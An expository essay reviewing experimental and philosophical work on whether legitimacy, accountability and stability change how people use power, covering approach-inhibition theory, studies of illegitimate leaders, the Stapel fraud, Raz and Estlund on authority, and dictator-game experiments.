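# Legitimacy, accountability and stability as conditions on how power affects conduct

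## Power and the three conditions said to change its effects

Social psychologists define power as asymmetric control over outcomes that other people value. A manager who sets salaries has power over her staff, and a landlord has it over a tenant with nowhere else to go. People have long worried about what power does to those who hold it. *Interpersonal Power* (2015), a review of the management research by Sturm and Antonakis, notes that Plato wanted to keep people out of office if it would tempt them to serve themselves. In experiments, which are much more recent, people given power sometimes cheat more, sometimes give more, and sometimes behave much like everyone else.

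On one popular view, the problem is how power is held rather than power itself. Its effects are said to depend on whether the holder came by it rightfully (legitimacy), has to answer for its use (accountability) and can count on keeping it (stability).

### Power and its neighbours

Status is the respect a person has in the eyes of others, and it can be low where power is high. A clerk who can hold up any building permit in town has power over the builders even if they all despise him. A retired surgeon whom former colleagues still revere has high status but no longer decides anything. Magee and Galinsky, in *Social Hierarchy*, call power and status two distinct bases of hierarchy, and add that both kinds of hierarchy tend to reinforce themselves. Authority is power that comes with a recognised role, so a blackmailer has power but not authority. Influence is an actual change in what someone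 else thinks or does. Since people can leave their power unused, Sturm and Antonakis treat influence as an outcome of power rather than a synonym for it.

They also think that defining power as control over resources is too narrow. If a woman has promised to help a man and values her word too much to break it, he has power over her, although he controls nothing she needs. They prefer to define power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is latitude to act, and a duty to answer for one's decisions reduces it, so on this definition a minister who must explain herself to parliament has somewhat less power. On the definition in terms of outcomes, she has the same power plus a constraint. That definition is more useful for a question about conditions, because one can ask how the constraint affects her conduct.

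### The approach-inhibition theory

Much of the experimental work on power from the past twenty years derives from a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. The theory starts with powerful people's surroundings rather than their character. Powerful people have more rewards within reach, and fewer people can punish or obstruct them. People without power face more threat, punishment and social constraint.

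Keltner and colleagues then connect these surroundings to two tendencies that psychologists had already described. Approach is the tendency to pursue rewards and act. Guinote (2016), in a later review, defines it as the energising of behaviour towards desired objects, events and possibilities. Inhibition is the tendency to watch for threats and hold back. Rewards and freedom activate approach, while threat and constraint activate inhibition. Keltner and colleagues therefore predict that powerful people will feel better, notice rewards, think quickly and automatically, and act with few inhibitions. Powerless people should feel worse, attend to threats and to other people's interests, think more carefully, and restrain themselves.

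Boldness follows directly from the theory, but selfishness takes one more step. Other people can be useful to someone pursuing a reward, and the theory proposes that power makes its holder more inclined to see them as means to his own ends. In the theory, power also weakens the inhibitions that ordinarily stop a person from taking more than his share, such as fear of reprisal or close attention to how others are reacting. He therefore finds it easier to speak first in a meeting, and also to interrupt.

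Power may have these effects simply by making people act more readily on what they already want. If so, a person who wants to help should help more when given power. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) describes an earlier finding of this kind, in which students who keep a tally of their fair share used power selfishly and students with a more communal outlook did not.

The theory has held up fairly well on average. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) judged it well supported in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 1,712 effect sizes from many studies, covering 813 samples and nearly 270,000 participants. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition, and feelings accounted for more of its effect on behaviour than thoughts did. According to *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account from the W. P. Carey School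 of Business at Sabey's university, power was associated with helping and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power there to caffeine, which boosts whatever is already present.

That comparison shows a little more than average associations can. The same mixture of helping and harassment would appear if circumstances, rather than character, determined whether power led to one or the other.

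### What a moderator is

A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Suppose an experimenter gives half of her participants power over a partner, tells half of each group that they will have to explain their conduct afterwards, and counts how many cheat. Accountability is a moderator if it changes the effect of power on cheating.

| | Low power: share who cheat | High power: share who cheat | Effect of power |
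|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ask for an explanation | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Participants must explain themselves | 20% | 20% | none |

Averaged over both rows, power raises cheating by 10 points, but neither group shows an effect of that size. Accountability is a moderator here because the effect of power depends on it.

If the bottom row were instead 10% and 30%, accountability would reduce cheating at both levels of power. That reduction would be worthwhile, but power would still add 20 points, so accountability would not moderate its effect. People who claim that accountable power does less harm rarely say whether they mean less harm overall or a smaller effect of power, and much of the evidence cannot distinguish the two. For example, a comparison of closely and loosely supervised chief executives has no low-power group.

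Laboratory work can cover all four combinations of high or low power with or without accountability. In the three studies in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, whose results roughly matched the table, powerful leaders who had to account for themselves acted less self-servingly than powerful leaders who did not, and accountability made less difference to leaders with little power.

### Legitimacy, accountability and stability

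Legitimacy concerns whether a power relation is rightful. Felt legitimacy is the belief, among the powerful or those under them, that the relation is fair or rightful. Normative legitimacy is an actual right to hold and use power, regardless of what anyone believes. Experimenters can manipulate the belief far more easily than the right. People may think power is rightful because its holder deserves it or because those subject to it have agreed to it, and either reason can hold without the other.

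Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock breaks it down into who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. With so many parts, it is hardly a single variable. Tetlock does not think its effects are always good. Some people respond by conforming to the views of whoever will judge them.

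Power is stable to the extent that its holder is unlikely to lose it. A judge with a fixed term and a dictator with a loyal guard are both secure in this sense. The argument for stability is that people who fear losing their position will use their power to keep it. But stability can gradually become entrenchment, which protects holders from removal even when they perform or behave badly.

The claim at issue is that people use power better when it is legitimate, accountable and stable. "Better" here means with less cheating, self-dealing and harm to the people subject to that power.

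Approach-inhibition theory supports only part of this. Keltner and colleagues included accountability and the stability of power relations among the conditions that should alter power's effects, but not legitimacy. (A later model by Keltner et al. (2008) gave more weight to the group, which grants power to individuals and constrains their use of it.) Accountability should restrain power holders because it restores some of the constraint that power removes. By the theory's logic, stability should make them bolder and, when it benefits them, more selfish, because someone who cannot lose the position has one less threat to watch for. Felt legitimacy should work in the same direction as stability if people who see their power as rightful worry less about being challenged.

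So the popular claim requires a second mechanism, in which a threat to powerful people makes them defensive and grasping instead of cautious. Quite possibly, both mechanisms exist and the kind of threat determines which one operates, but the theory alone does not show whether this is so.

### How laboratories create power

In a recall task, participants write about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them. The method suits an assumption stated in *From power to action* (Galinsky et al., 2003), that most people experience power at some time and that the experience transforms them. Recall can show what a feeling of power does, but it gives participants no actual control over anything, and they choose their own episodes. One may remember a captaincy she won fairly, while another may remember the summer he bullied his brother. Legitimacy, accountability and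 stability therefore vary from memory to memory, and researchers usually do not record them.

Word primes are an even weaker manipulation. Participants unscramble sentences containing words related to power, and the experimenter then tests whether a later judgement shifts. At most, this shows how having the idea of power in mind affects people's judgement.

With assigned roles, the experimenter makes one participant the boss of another, with a say over the other's work or payment. This method comes closest to power as control over outcomes. Because the roles are assigned at random, a difference in conduct must come from the role and not from the sort of person who seeks it. The experimenter can also decide whether the boss earned the role, must justify decisions, or may lose the position halfway through, so the method is well suited to studying legitimacy, accountability and stability. However,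 the power lasts perhaps an hour and is held over a stranger, with little at stake.

Samples in this field are often small (the first three studies by Kim and Guinote had 204, 179 and 141 participants), and psychologists have argued over word primes in particular since several well-known priming effects failed to replicate. Sturm and Antonakis also object that participants may guess how the experimenter expects a powerful person to behave and act accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. They want more experiments with real power and real money.

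Studies of people who hold power at work avoid the artificiality but introduce self-selection, since corrupt people may seek power in the first place. Kim and Guinote tested this by asking 179 employees to throw a virtual die five times and report the total. Anyone who reached 14 would be offered a well-paid extra study. The die was rigged so that the five throws totalled 12, but 63 people (35%) claimed 14 or more.

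People with power at work were more likely to lie. They also scored higher on dominance, the tendency to behave forcefully and assertively towards others, and the association between power and lying was no longer statistically significant after controlling for dominance. In two further studies that assigned power at random, its effects were inconsistent. Kim and Guinote suggest that power and dishonesty may be linked because of the kind of people who gain power, not because of power itself.

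That may be right, but the die study supports it less strongly than it appears to. Adding dominance to the model reduced the coefficient for power only from 0.360 to 0.299. Most of the association remained, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

### The average effects

Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples from 95 articles and found that unethical behaviour rose with power and fell with status. Both effects ran partly through moral cognition, or how people think about right and wrong. Through this route, status reduced unethical behaviour more than power increased it. Both indirect effects were stronger in cultures with higher power distance, meaning greater acceptance of unequal power.

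An earlier study by Blader and Chen, which Sturm and Antonakis cite, found the same opposition in how people treat others, with status linked to fairer treatment and power to less fair treatment. A senior surgeon usually has both power and status. If the two have opposite effects, researchers who measure only rank may find little effect and wrongly conclude that power is harmless.

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, drew another distinction, between objective power, which a person's position confers, as with a chief executive, and subjective power, the person's own sense of being able to influence others. Across 154 articles and 245 samples from 2003 to 2023, the two correlated quite differently with behaviour. The figures below are statistically corrected correlations, each with the number of effect sizes it is based on.

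| | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective power | 0.093 (39) | 0.088 (5) |
| Subjective power | 0.233 (154) | −0.160 (63) |

The sense of power accounted for about 89% of the explained variation in approach behaviour, and position for about 11%. Contrary to the theory, position was associated with slightly more inhibition. Wei and Jiao conclude that high office directly restrains people, while the feeling of power that comes with it makes them less inhibited. The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on five effect sizes, and the interval printed for the spread of the true effects (0.161 to 0.553) does not contain the estimate of 0.088, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

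Wei and Jiao also split approach behaviour into a benign kind, such as speaking up and innovating, and a harmful kind, such as deceit, aggression, corruption and abusive leadership. Power correlated almost equally with the two, at 0.213 for the benign kind and 0.192 for the harmful kind. Its correlation with considerate forms of inhibited behaviour, such as helping and donating (the subject of a separate meta-analysis), was −0.074, too close to zero to count as an effect.

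A correlation of 0.192 is small, leaving more than 96% of the variation in harmful conduct to other factors, and before correction it was only 0.113. The true correlation seems to vary widely between settings, which is more informative than its average size. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the true values lie between −0.171 and 0.509, so powerful people behave much worse than the powerless in some settings and somewhat better in others. Such a wide spread would be expected if moderators affected the correlation, but it cannot show which ones do.

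In the nine samples that measured both, holding a powerful position and feeling powerful correlated at 0.424, so many people hold office without feeling especially powerful. They could well include people who doubt their right to the position or expect to lose it. If so, legitimacy and stability would alter conduct partly by altering how powerful the holder feels. On these averages, a holder who feels more powerful is more likely both to speak up and to cheat.

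## How illegitimate power changes the behaviour of those who hold it

A person who doubts his right to a position might use its power more gently than someone who feels entitled to it. Or he might use it worse, because he expects others to share his doubts and push him out. The four experiments in *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues, 2008) fit the first possibility better, so they give some reason to doubt that people use legitimate power better than illegitimate power.

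### Approach with and without a right to power

Lammers and colleagues asked whether power still leads to approach when the holder has no right to it. They compared high with low power, and legitimate with illegitimate positions at each level. Across the series they used recall tasks, word tasks and assigned roles. In the recall task, some participants wrote about a position they believed they were entitled to, and others about one they believed they were not. Legitimacy here means deserving one's place, which is only one of the word's meanings.

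The first experiment measured approach itself. The others measured two tendencies that usually go with it, readiness to negotiate and willingness to take risks.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Change among the powerful when power was illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Approach | Clear drop, from 5.87 to 5.44 |
| 2 | 101 | Readiness to negotiate | Borderline drop |
| 3 | 92 | Risk preference | Drop not statistically significant |
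| 4 | 104 | Risk preference | Drop not statistically significant, from 25.9% to 19.2% choosing the risky option |

The powerful showed more approach than the powerless when power was legitimate, but when it was illegitimate, the powerless showed as much approach as the powerful, or more. Legitimacy therefore moderated the effect of power. This interaction could arise because illegitimacy holds the powerful back or because it emboldens the powerless.

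Only Experiment 1 shows clearly that illegitimacy held the powerful back. The percentages in Experiment 4 are consistent with risky choices by 7 of 27 powerful participants when their power was legitimate and 5 of 26 when it was illegitimate, so two more risky choices in the illegitimate group would have eliminated the drop. Since the effect of power on risk-taking still changed with legitimacy, much of the change must have come from powerless participants, who took more risks when their low position was illegitimate. The powerful may also have taken fewer risks, but with about 25 people in each group, the risk experiments could have detected only a large drop.

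The 2008 experiments support the claim that legitimacy moderates the effect of power on approach. They give much less consistent support to the claim that illegitimacy restrains powerful people, although a reader of the summary could easily confuse the two.

The recall task has another weakness. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. People may well find it harder to recall having power they did not deserve, so part of the difference between the legitimate and illegitimate groups could reflect the effort of remembering. The word and role versions do not depend on personal memories, and the interaction appeared with them too.

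### Judging oneself and judging others

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports five experiments on whether powerful people hold others to stricter moral standards than they apply to themselves. The last experiment, with 105 Dutch students, varied legitimacy with the same kind of recall task. Participants then considered someone who needs a bicycle, can't afford one, and keeps an abandoned one instead of taking it to the police. Some rated how acceptable this would be if they did it themselves, and others if other people did it, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable).

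| | Legitimate, high power | Legitimate, low power | Illegitimate, high power | Illegitimate, low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the bicycle oneself | 6.90 | 4.38 | 3.87 | 4.29 |
| Other people keeping it | 5.09 | 4.69 | 6.00 | 5.07 |

People who recalled legitimate power were more lenient towards themselves than towards others, although the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). Those who recalled illegitimate power were significantly stricter with themselves than with others (p = 0.01). Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky call this reversal "hypercrisy", meaning excessive criticism of oneself. They think that power makes people hypocritical by making them feel entitled, and that it no longer does so once the sense of entitlement is gone.

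The illegitimately powerful rated themselves much as the powerless did, as one would expect on that account. It is less clear why they were so lenient towards other people. Perhaps people who feel they have no right to be in charge also feel they have no right to condemn anyone.

This evidence for restraint is suggestive, but it rests on a single hypothetical question about a bicycle. Each participant judged either themselves or others, so no individual applied a double standard, and the "hypocrisy" is a difference between groups of about 13 people.

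The paper's first experiment measured actual cheating. Half of its 61 participants threw dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would receive, and those who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it. However, the experiment did not vary legitimacy. The paper therefore offers evidence that power increases cheating and that illegitimacy changes moral judgement, but none that illegitimate power-holders cheat less.

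Another reason for care is that the second author, Diederik Stapel, was a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for years. *Levelt* (2012), an article on the official inquiry in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers, counts 55 fraudulent publications and says the inquiry found no co-author directly involved. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) reports that Lammers had stated on his university page that he had gathered the data for all the papers listed there, or had personally overseen its collection. He had left off one article because he had doubts about it. The newspaper compared publication lists and found that the omitted article was not the one discussed here but another, on power and income.

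*Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an annotated reading list, cites Lammers as saying that the inquiry committee cleared the hypocrisy paper. This is a second-hand account from a co-author, though it fits his earlier statement. In the accepted manuscript, the test statistics in the text and the table imply different numbers of participants for the third and fourth experiments, but the figures for the legitimacy experiment are consistent. Stapel was not an author of the 2008 paper, so none of this affects the results on approach.

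### From less approach to better conduct

Suppose that illegitimacy really does make powerful people less bold. One could then argue that it makes them behave better:

1. Power increases approach when its holders feel entitled to it.
2. Powerful people show less approach when they feel they have no right to their power.
3. Powerful people who show less approach do less harm.
4. Therefore, people with illegitimate power do less harm than people with legitimate power.

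The conclusion contradicts the popular claim about legitimacy, so it matters whether the argument is sound. The 2008 experiments provide evidence about approach under legitimate and illegitimate power, but they did not measure harm, so the inference from approach to harm needs other support.

Approach behaviour can be harmless or even necessary. Opening a negotiation wrongs nobody, and a union representative who is reluctant to do so is failing the members. Since Wei and Jiao found power about equally linked to benign and harmful approach behaviour, anything that weakens approach in general should reduce both. For example, a hospital administrator who knows she got her job through an uncle may never falsify her expenses, but she may also never confront the senior surgeon whose patients keep dying.

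The reason for an administrator's caution can also affect how she treats other people. She may hold back because she thinks she has no right to take more than she already has, or because a conspicuous mistake would lead people to ask how she got the job. Either reason would lead her to avoid a risky investment. But if she could make her job safer by harming someone else, for instance by blocking a gifted deputy's promotion, the first reason would discourage her from doing so and the second would encourage her.

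A test of negotiating or risk-taking cannot distinguish these motives. Scruple explains the bicycle experiment better, since keeping a stray bicycle has nothing to do with keeping a job. An experimenter could separate the motives properly only by giving illegitimate power-holders a chance to hurt a subordinate in a way that protected their own position. Researchers in Granada and Louvain have come fairly close to doing that.

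### Guarding an undeserved position

Rodríguez-Bailón, Moya and Yzerbyt (2000), in *Why do superiors attend to negative stereotypic information about their subordinates*, studied what powerful people notice. They told psychology students at the University of Granada that they would work with two mathematics students to choose a flat, and that the group could win two CDs. Leaders would receive one CD automatically and decide which of the other two members deserved the second. Before the supposed meeting, participants read about their fictitious partners one trait at a time, while a computer recorded how long they spent on each trait.

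In the first study, which had 96 participants, leaders spent about 3.5 seconds on each unflattering trait that fitted the stereotype of a mathematics student, such as "rigid" or "stubborn", compared with 2.4 seconds in a control group without leaders. Nobody had given these leaders a good reason for being in charge, and Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues suspected that they were looking for one, since being in charge seems more reasonable if the people below you are rigid and stubborn.

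The second study tested this on 66 students in the role of leader. Some filled in a questionnaire on social skills and were told that their high scores made them likely to succeed as leaders. The others were told they had been chosen at random. The randomly chosen leaders spent 2.9 seconds on unflattering traits that fit the stereotype and 2.3 seconds on those that did not. Leaders who had supposedly earned the role showed no significant preference.

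However, the difference between the two groups in this pattern was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge that reading times alone do not show that the leaders went on to judge or treat anyone worse, and that a difference in mood might explain the result. The leaders who earned the role had also just received praise, so they may have felt more competent as well as more legitimate.

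Experimenters routinely assign the role of boss at random. If random selection is enough to make power illegitimate, some of the effects psychologists have attributed to power in general may be effects of illegitimate power, at least where participants know how they got the role.

The follow-up, *Cuando el poder ostentado es inmerecido* ("When power is undeserved", 2006), measured a decision. The same researchers told 73 Granada students that they would represent their fellow students at a conference and could each choose an assistant to work under them. The legitimate group heard that they owed their selection to a questionnaire and information from their professors. The illegitimate group heard that they had scored very badly but that a member of the selection committee had favoured them. This is much closer than a random draw to what people ordinarily mean by an illegitimate appointment.

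The participants then read about two candidates, one of whom came across as more competent and sociable than the other. On a seven-point scale, they rated the stronger candidate 5.15 on average and the weaker one 3.46, and legitimacy made no detectable difference to these ratings. Yet 32% of the illegitimate representatives chose the weaker candidate, compared with 12% of the legitimate ones. The illegitimate representatives had also asked for more information about the stronger candidate than about the weaker one, whereas the legitimate representatives had asked about both equally.

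Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues think the undeserving representatives may have felt insecure and avoided an assistant who might outshine them. They point to a study by Goodwin, Operario and Fiske, in which people low in dominance tended to hire the more competent candidates and people high in dominance did not. Dominant people want to keep power because of their temperament, and an illegitimate appointment may temporarily give other people a similar motive.

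This is the clearest sign in these experiments that illegitimate power can do harm. The better candidate loses a place, and whoever depends on the assistant gets worse help. But the evidence is slight. The difference only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and one of the analyses implies that the illegitimate group had only about 22 people, so 32% would be around seven. Most of the illegitimate representatives chose the stronger candidate. The manipulation was not very strong either. On a seven-point scale of how fair and legitimate their power felt, the legitimate group averaged only 3.9, just below the midpoint, and the illegitimate group averaged 2.86.

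People may also choose a weak assistant for reasons other than fear of a rival. A student who has just heard that she failed the questionnaire and got in through favouritism may feel in no position to reject somebody for being unimpressive. In the bicycle experiment, people with illegitimate power were lenient towards others, and the students could have chosen weak assistants out of similar leniency. The students' greater curiosity about the stronger candidate fits fear somewhat better, but it could equally be the ordinary interest of someone who has not yet decided.

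If fear explains the Granada results, they do not conflict with those on approach. Choosing an assistant who poses no threat is cautious. The same person could decline a gamble, avoid a difficult negotiation and surround himself with mediocre people, all to keep a position he does not think he deserves. Less approach would then go with more harm, at least to talented subordinates.

### Bolder subordinates

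The risk experiments suggest that illegitimacy also affects people without power. Willis, Guinote and Rodríguez-Bailón (2009), in *Illegitimacy Improves Goal Pursuit in Powerless Individuals*, compared people whose lack of power was legitimate with people for whom it was illegitimate. Those in the illegitimate condition decided on a course of action faster, used more flexible means and persisted longer in the face of difficulties. They resembled control participants in all these respects. People may therefore lose initiative when they accept their low position as rightful, rather than gain it when they see that position as wrongful.

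These people were only pursuing goals, not resisting a boss. But they are plausibly better equipped to resist one, and fear may hold them back less. Bukowski, Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues studied how people react to a threatening and more powerful group, and found that fear declined when the power relation was illegitimate and persisted when it was legitimate.

A person with illegitimate power may therefore face subordinates who are less afraid of him and harder to discourage. Their opposition could restrain him, as approach-inhibition theory would predict. It could also turn a vague unease about his position into a well-founded fear of losing it, which would strengthen any motive to choose weak assistants and look for faults in everyone else. Which happens probably depends on whether his subordinates can remove him.

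## Two meanings of legitimate power: deserved and consented to

In most experiments on illegitimate power, a legitimate leader was someone who deserved the job, and the people under him had no say in choosing him. But a citizen who calls her government illegitimate usually means that nobody voted for it, not that its ministers are unqualified. The difference could affect conduct, because leaders who think they earned their power may conclude that others owe them something, while those who think it was entrusted to them may feel obliged to the people who gave it.

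### Believing in a right to rule and having one

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. He explained why people regard commands as binding by pointing to tradition, a leader's exceptional personal qualities, and legally enacted rules. Cyr (2019), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, quotes Weber as writing that a legal norm may arise by agreement or by imposition and still carry a claim to obedience, at least from the organisation's members. For Weber, then, people can accept an order as binding without having agreed to it.

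The political theorist David Beetham argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that rulers do not become legitimate just because people believe they are. If they did, a dictator could become more legitimate by improving his propaganda. Beetham asked whether rulers follow established rules, whether beliefs shared by rulers and subjects support those rules, and whether subjects have shown consent through their actions. These criteria are stricter than Weber's, but power that meets them may not be normatively legitimate, because the shared beliefs can be wrong.

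Experiments on power-holders almost always concern felt legitimacy, and usually the holder's own feeling, however mistaken it may be.

### Four ways to come by power

Suppose a fishing cooperative needs a manager to set each boat's quota. Four possible managers show how deservingness and consent come apart.

| Manager | Deserves the position? | Has the members' consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The ablest skipper, who takes the books and changes the locks | Yes, if competence is enough | No |
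| A popular member who wins the vote but cannot do the sums | No | Yes |
| A member whose name comes out of a hat | Only by luck | Only if the members agreed to draw lots |
| The last manager's daughter, who inherits the job | Only if she has learned it | Only if the members accept inheritance |

The usurper and the elected incompetent are the clear cases of power with only one kind of legitimacy. With the lottery, people can consent to the method without wanting the person it selects. The heir may be the best person for the job because her father trained her so well, but she did nothing to earn that advantage over other children. Being the best person for the job and having earned that advantage are therefore separate parts of deserving power.

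We can't tell from this how the managers see themselves. The heir may think of herself as a born leader or as a caretaker for the next generation, and the popular member may take his victory as proof that he can do the sums after all.

### Whether competence gives a right to command

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the usurper his best defence. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authority has to serve the people who obey it. Its central part is the normal justification thesis, which *The Service Conception* states in terms of the reasons that apply to a person whether or not anyone commands her. The argument runs roughly as follows:

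1. People have reasons to act in certain ways regardless of anyone's commands.
2. On some matters, a person will conform better to those reasons if she lets another's directives guide her than if she does not (the normal justification thesis).
3. On those matters, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. She is able to know that this is so.
5. Therefore, the other person has authority over her on those matters.

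A novice sailor in a storm has good reason to want to stay alive, and she will probably do better by obeying an experienced skipper than by working out each manoeuvre herself. The skipper has authority over how the boat is handled, but not over other parts of her life, such as her marriage. His authority also has little to do with reward. Forty years of hard work would give him no authority if he had learned nothing from them, so Raz's thesis supports basing authority on competence, but not on deservingness in general.

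The main objection is that the thesis leaves out how a ruler came to power. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. If the usurper and an elected manager would set identical quotas, the members would do equally well by obeying either, but most of them would surely think the changed locks mattered. Raz can reply that choosing a manager is one of the matters on which deciding for oneself is important. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies heavily on the third premise.

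The fourth premise also has problems. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises the requirement that people be able to judge reliably whether an authority is legitimate. For example, members who cannot judge fish stocks may be unable to tell whether their manager can.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) grants that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones, but he denies that this expertise gives them authority. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He is arguing against epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, rather than Raz in particular, but the argument would count equally against the skipper who changes the locks,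 or against someone who claimed the right to rule because an AI system had made him wise.

1. Nobody may rule others by force without a justification that all qualified points of view can accept.
2. A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken.
3. For any group of supposed experts, some qualified point of view will doubt that they are the experts.
4. Therefore, expertise alone does not give anyone a right to rule.

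"Qualified" excludes people whose objections carry no moral weight, such as those who reject a law because they believe their race should rule the others. In Estlund's own example, even if one church has the truth, its leaders may not coerce unbelievers based on doctrines that unbelievers can reasonably doubt. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe this appeal to disagreement as one of two standard objections to epistocracy. The other is that experts may have biases, even unintended ones, that make their decisions worse.

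Estlund does not think fairness alone can replace expertise. Flipping a coin treats everyone equally, since nobody can influence the outcome, but few people would accept it as a way of making laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury got it wrong, because the procedure tends to find the truth and everyone can see that it does. On this view, impartiality alone would not justify choosing a manager by drawing names from a hat.

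He does not require actual consent, either, since most people have never consented to their government. He thinks it is enough that refusing consent would have been wrong, and he calls this normative consent. He also does not object to bosses as such. He says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, that the question of what makes someone boss can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

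Critics attack the first and third premises together. If a reasonable doubt is enough to defeat experts' claim to rule, it may be enough to defeat a majority's claim too, since a reasonable person can doubt that voters do better than a coin toss. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a different reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who says his case for epistocracy depends on incompetent people lacking a right to rule, not on experts having one. He could therefore accept Estlund's question and also ask it of incompetent people who win elections.

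Brennan's reply has some force, because a vote does not obviously entitle an incompetent person to endanger others. But under any theory, people with a right to rule can still behave badly, as when an elected manager steals from the till, and usurpers can be honest. Finding out whether either kind of legitimacy improves behaviour requires looking at how people act when they believe they have it.

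### Earned roles and earned money

Economists have studied deservingness mainly through dictator games, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Dictators usually give some of the money away, although a purely self-interested one would keep it all.

In an earlier bargaining experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, two people had to agree on how to split $14. If they failed to agree, one of them, the controller, would receive $12. When the controller was chosen by chance, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller accepted $7 when he could have had $12. When the controller had won the role in a game, and the instructions stressed that he had earned it, only 4 of 22 pairs split it evenly.

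*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991), the working paper behind a 1994 article, applied the idea to the dictator game. Students who scored highest on a current-events quiz became sellers, and the price they chose determined how the pair divided $10. These sellers offered significantly less than sellers who had not earned the role (p = 0.01). Only 4% gave away $4, and none gave half.

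The effect on the leader's own behaviour is clear, but deserving the role may not be the reason for it. The experimenters told the winners that they had "earned the right" to be sellers, which could sound like permission to be greedy. Hoffman and colleagues recognised this and ran another version in which nobody, including the experimenters, could learn what a particular dictator had given. Nobody had earned their role in this version, yet two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing. Perhaps people give partly to avoid looking greedy, and those who have earned their role give less because they have an excuse that observers will accept.

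In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), dictators earned the money rather than the role. When they were also completely anonymous, about 95% gave nothing. However, keeping one's own wages is hardly an abuse of power. Politicians and chief executives mostly control money that other people have produced, and the experiment did not test how dictators would treat such money.

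Oxoby and Spraggon (2004) tested this in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* with 168 pairs of students. In one group the dictators earned the money by answering exam questions, and every one kept all of it. In another the recipients sat the exam, and the dictators decided how much of the proceeds to give them. A score no better than guessing earned $10, and higher scores earned $20 or $40.

| Sum to divide | Gave nothing, money unearned | Gave nothing, recipient earned it | Gave more than half, recipient earned it |
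|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% |

When the money was unearned, no dictator gave more than half. When the recipients had earned it, the most common offers were $0 out of $10, $10 out of $20 and $30 out of $40. Each of these offers left the dictator with $10, the amount a recipient could produce without trying. Many dictators seem to have thought that anything beyond this belonged to the person who had worked for it.

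A sense of desert leads people to respect other people's claims as well as their own, so it does not make them selfish in general. The danger is that a leader may claim whatever he controls, and not only what he produced. Two studies of leaders give some reason to think that people do this.

De Cremer and van Dijk (2005), in *When and why leaders put themselves first*, told 81 students that they belonged to a group of five sharing a fund of 900 Dutch guilders, which made an equal share 180. Each could take as much as they liked, but if the group took too much, everybody would get nothing. Students who were told they had been randomly chosen as leaders took 205 guilders on average, and followers took 188. Leaders also felt more entitled to an above-average share, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of the difference. But all the students answered the question about entitlement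 before they took any money, and the question may have prompted some leaders to feel entitled.

These leaders were chosen by lottery and had no claim on the fund except their title, yet a title seems to come with a belief about what leaders deserve. In a later study, *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources*, van Dijk and de Cremer (2006) found that leaders with a self-interested outlook took more than leaders with a prosocial one, again because they felt more entitled.

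In their second study in 2005, De Cremer and van Dijk made all 67 participants leaders, then told half that they had scored well on a test of managerial skills and the other half that they had scored poorly. Those told they had scored well took more from the fund and departed further from equal shares.

This is the most direct evidence that deserving a position makes leaders take more for themselves, but the two groups differed in more than legitimacy. One had just received praise and the other criticism. No third group heard nothing about its scores, so the result could mean that criticism made people modest. The instructions also said that the roles had been assigned at random, so the high scorers were suited to leadership but had not won it.

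### Leaders whom the group chose

Elections could affect the conduct of voters or of leaders, and some of the best-known results concern only voters. Van Vugt and De Cremer (1999), in *Leadership in social dilemmas*, found that people preferred leaders whom the group had elected from its own members, especially if they identified strongly with the group. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) had farmers from 50 communities in Uganda contribute to a common fund under a monitor who could punish them. The farmers contributed more under a monitor they had elected than under one chosen by lottery, but a monitor whom people obey more readily could still misuse the job.

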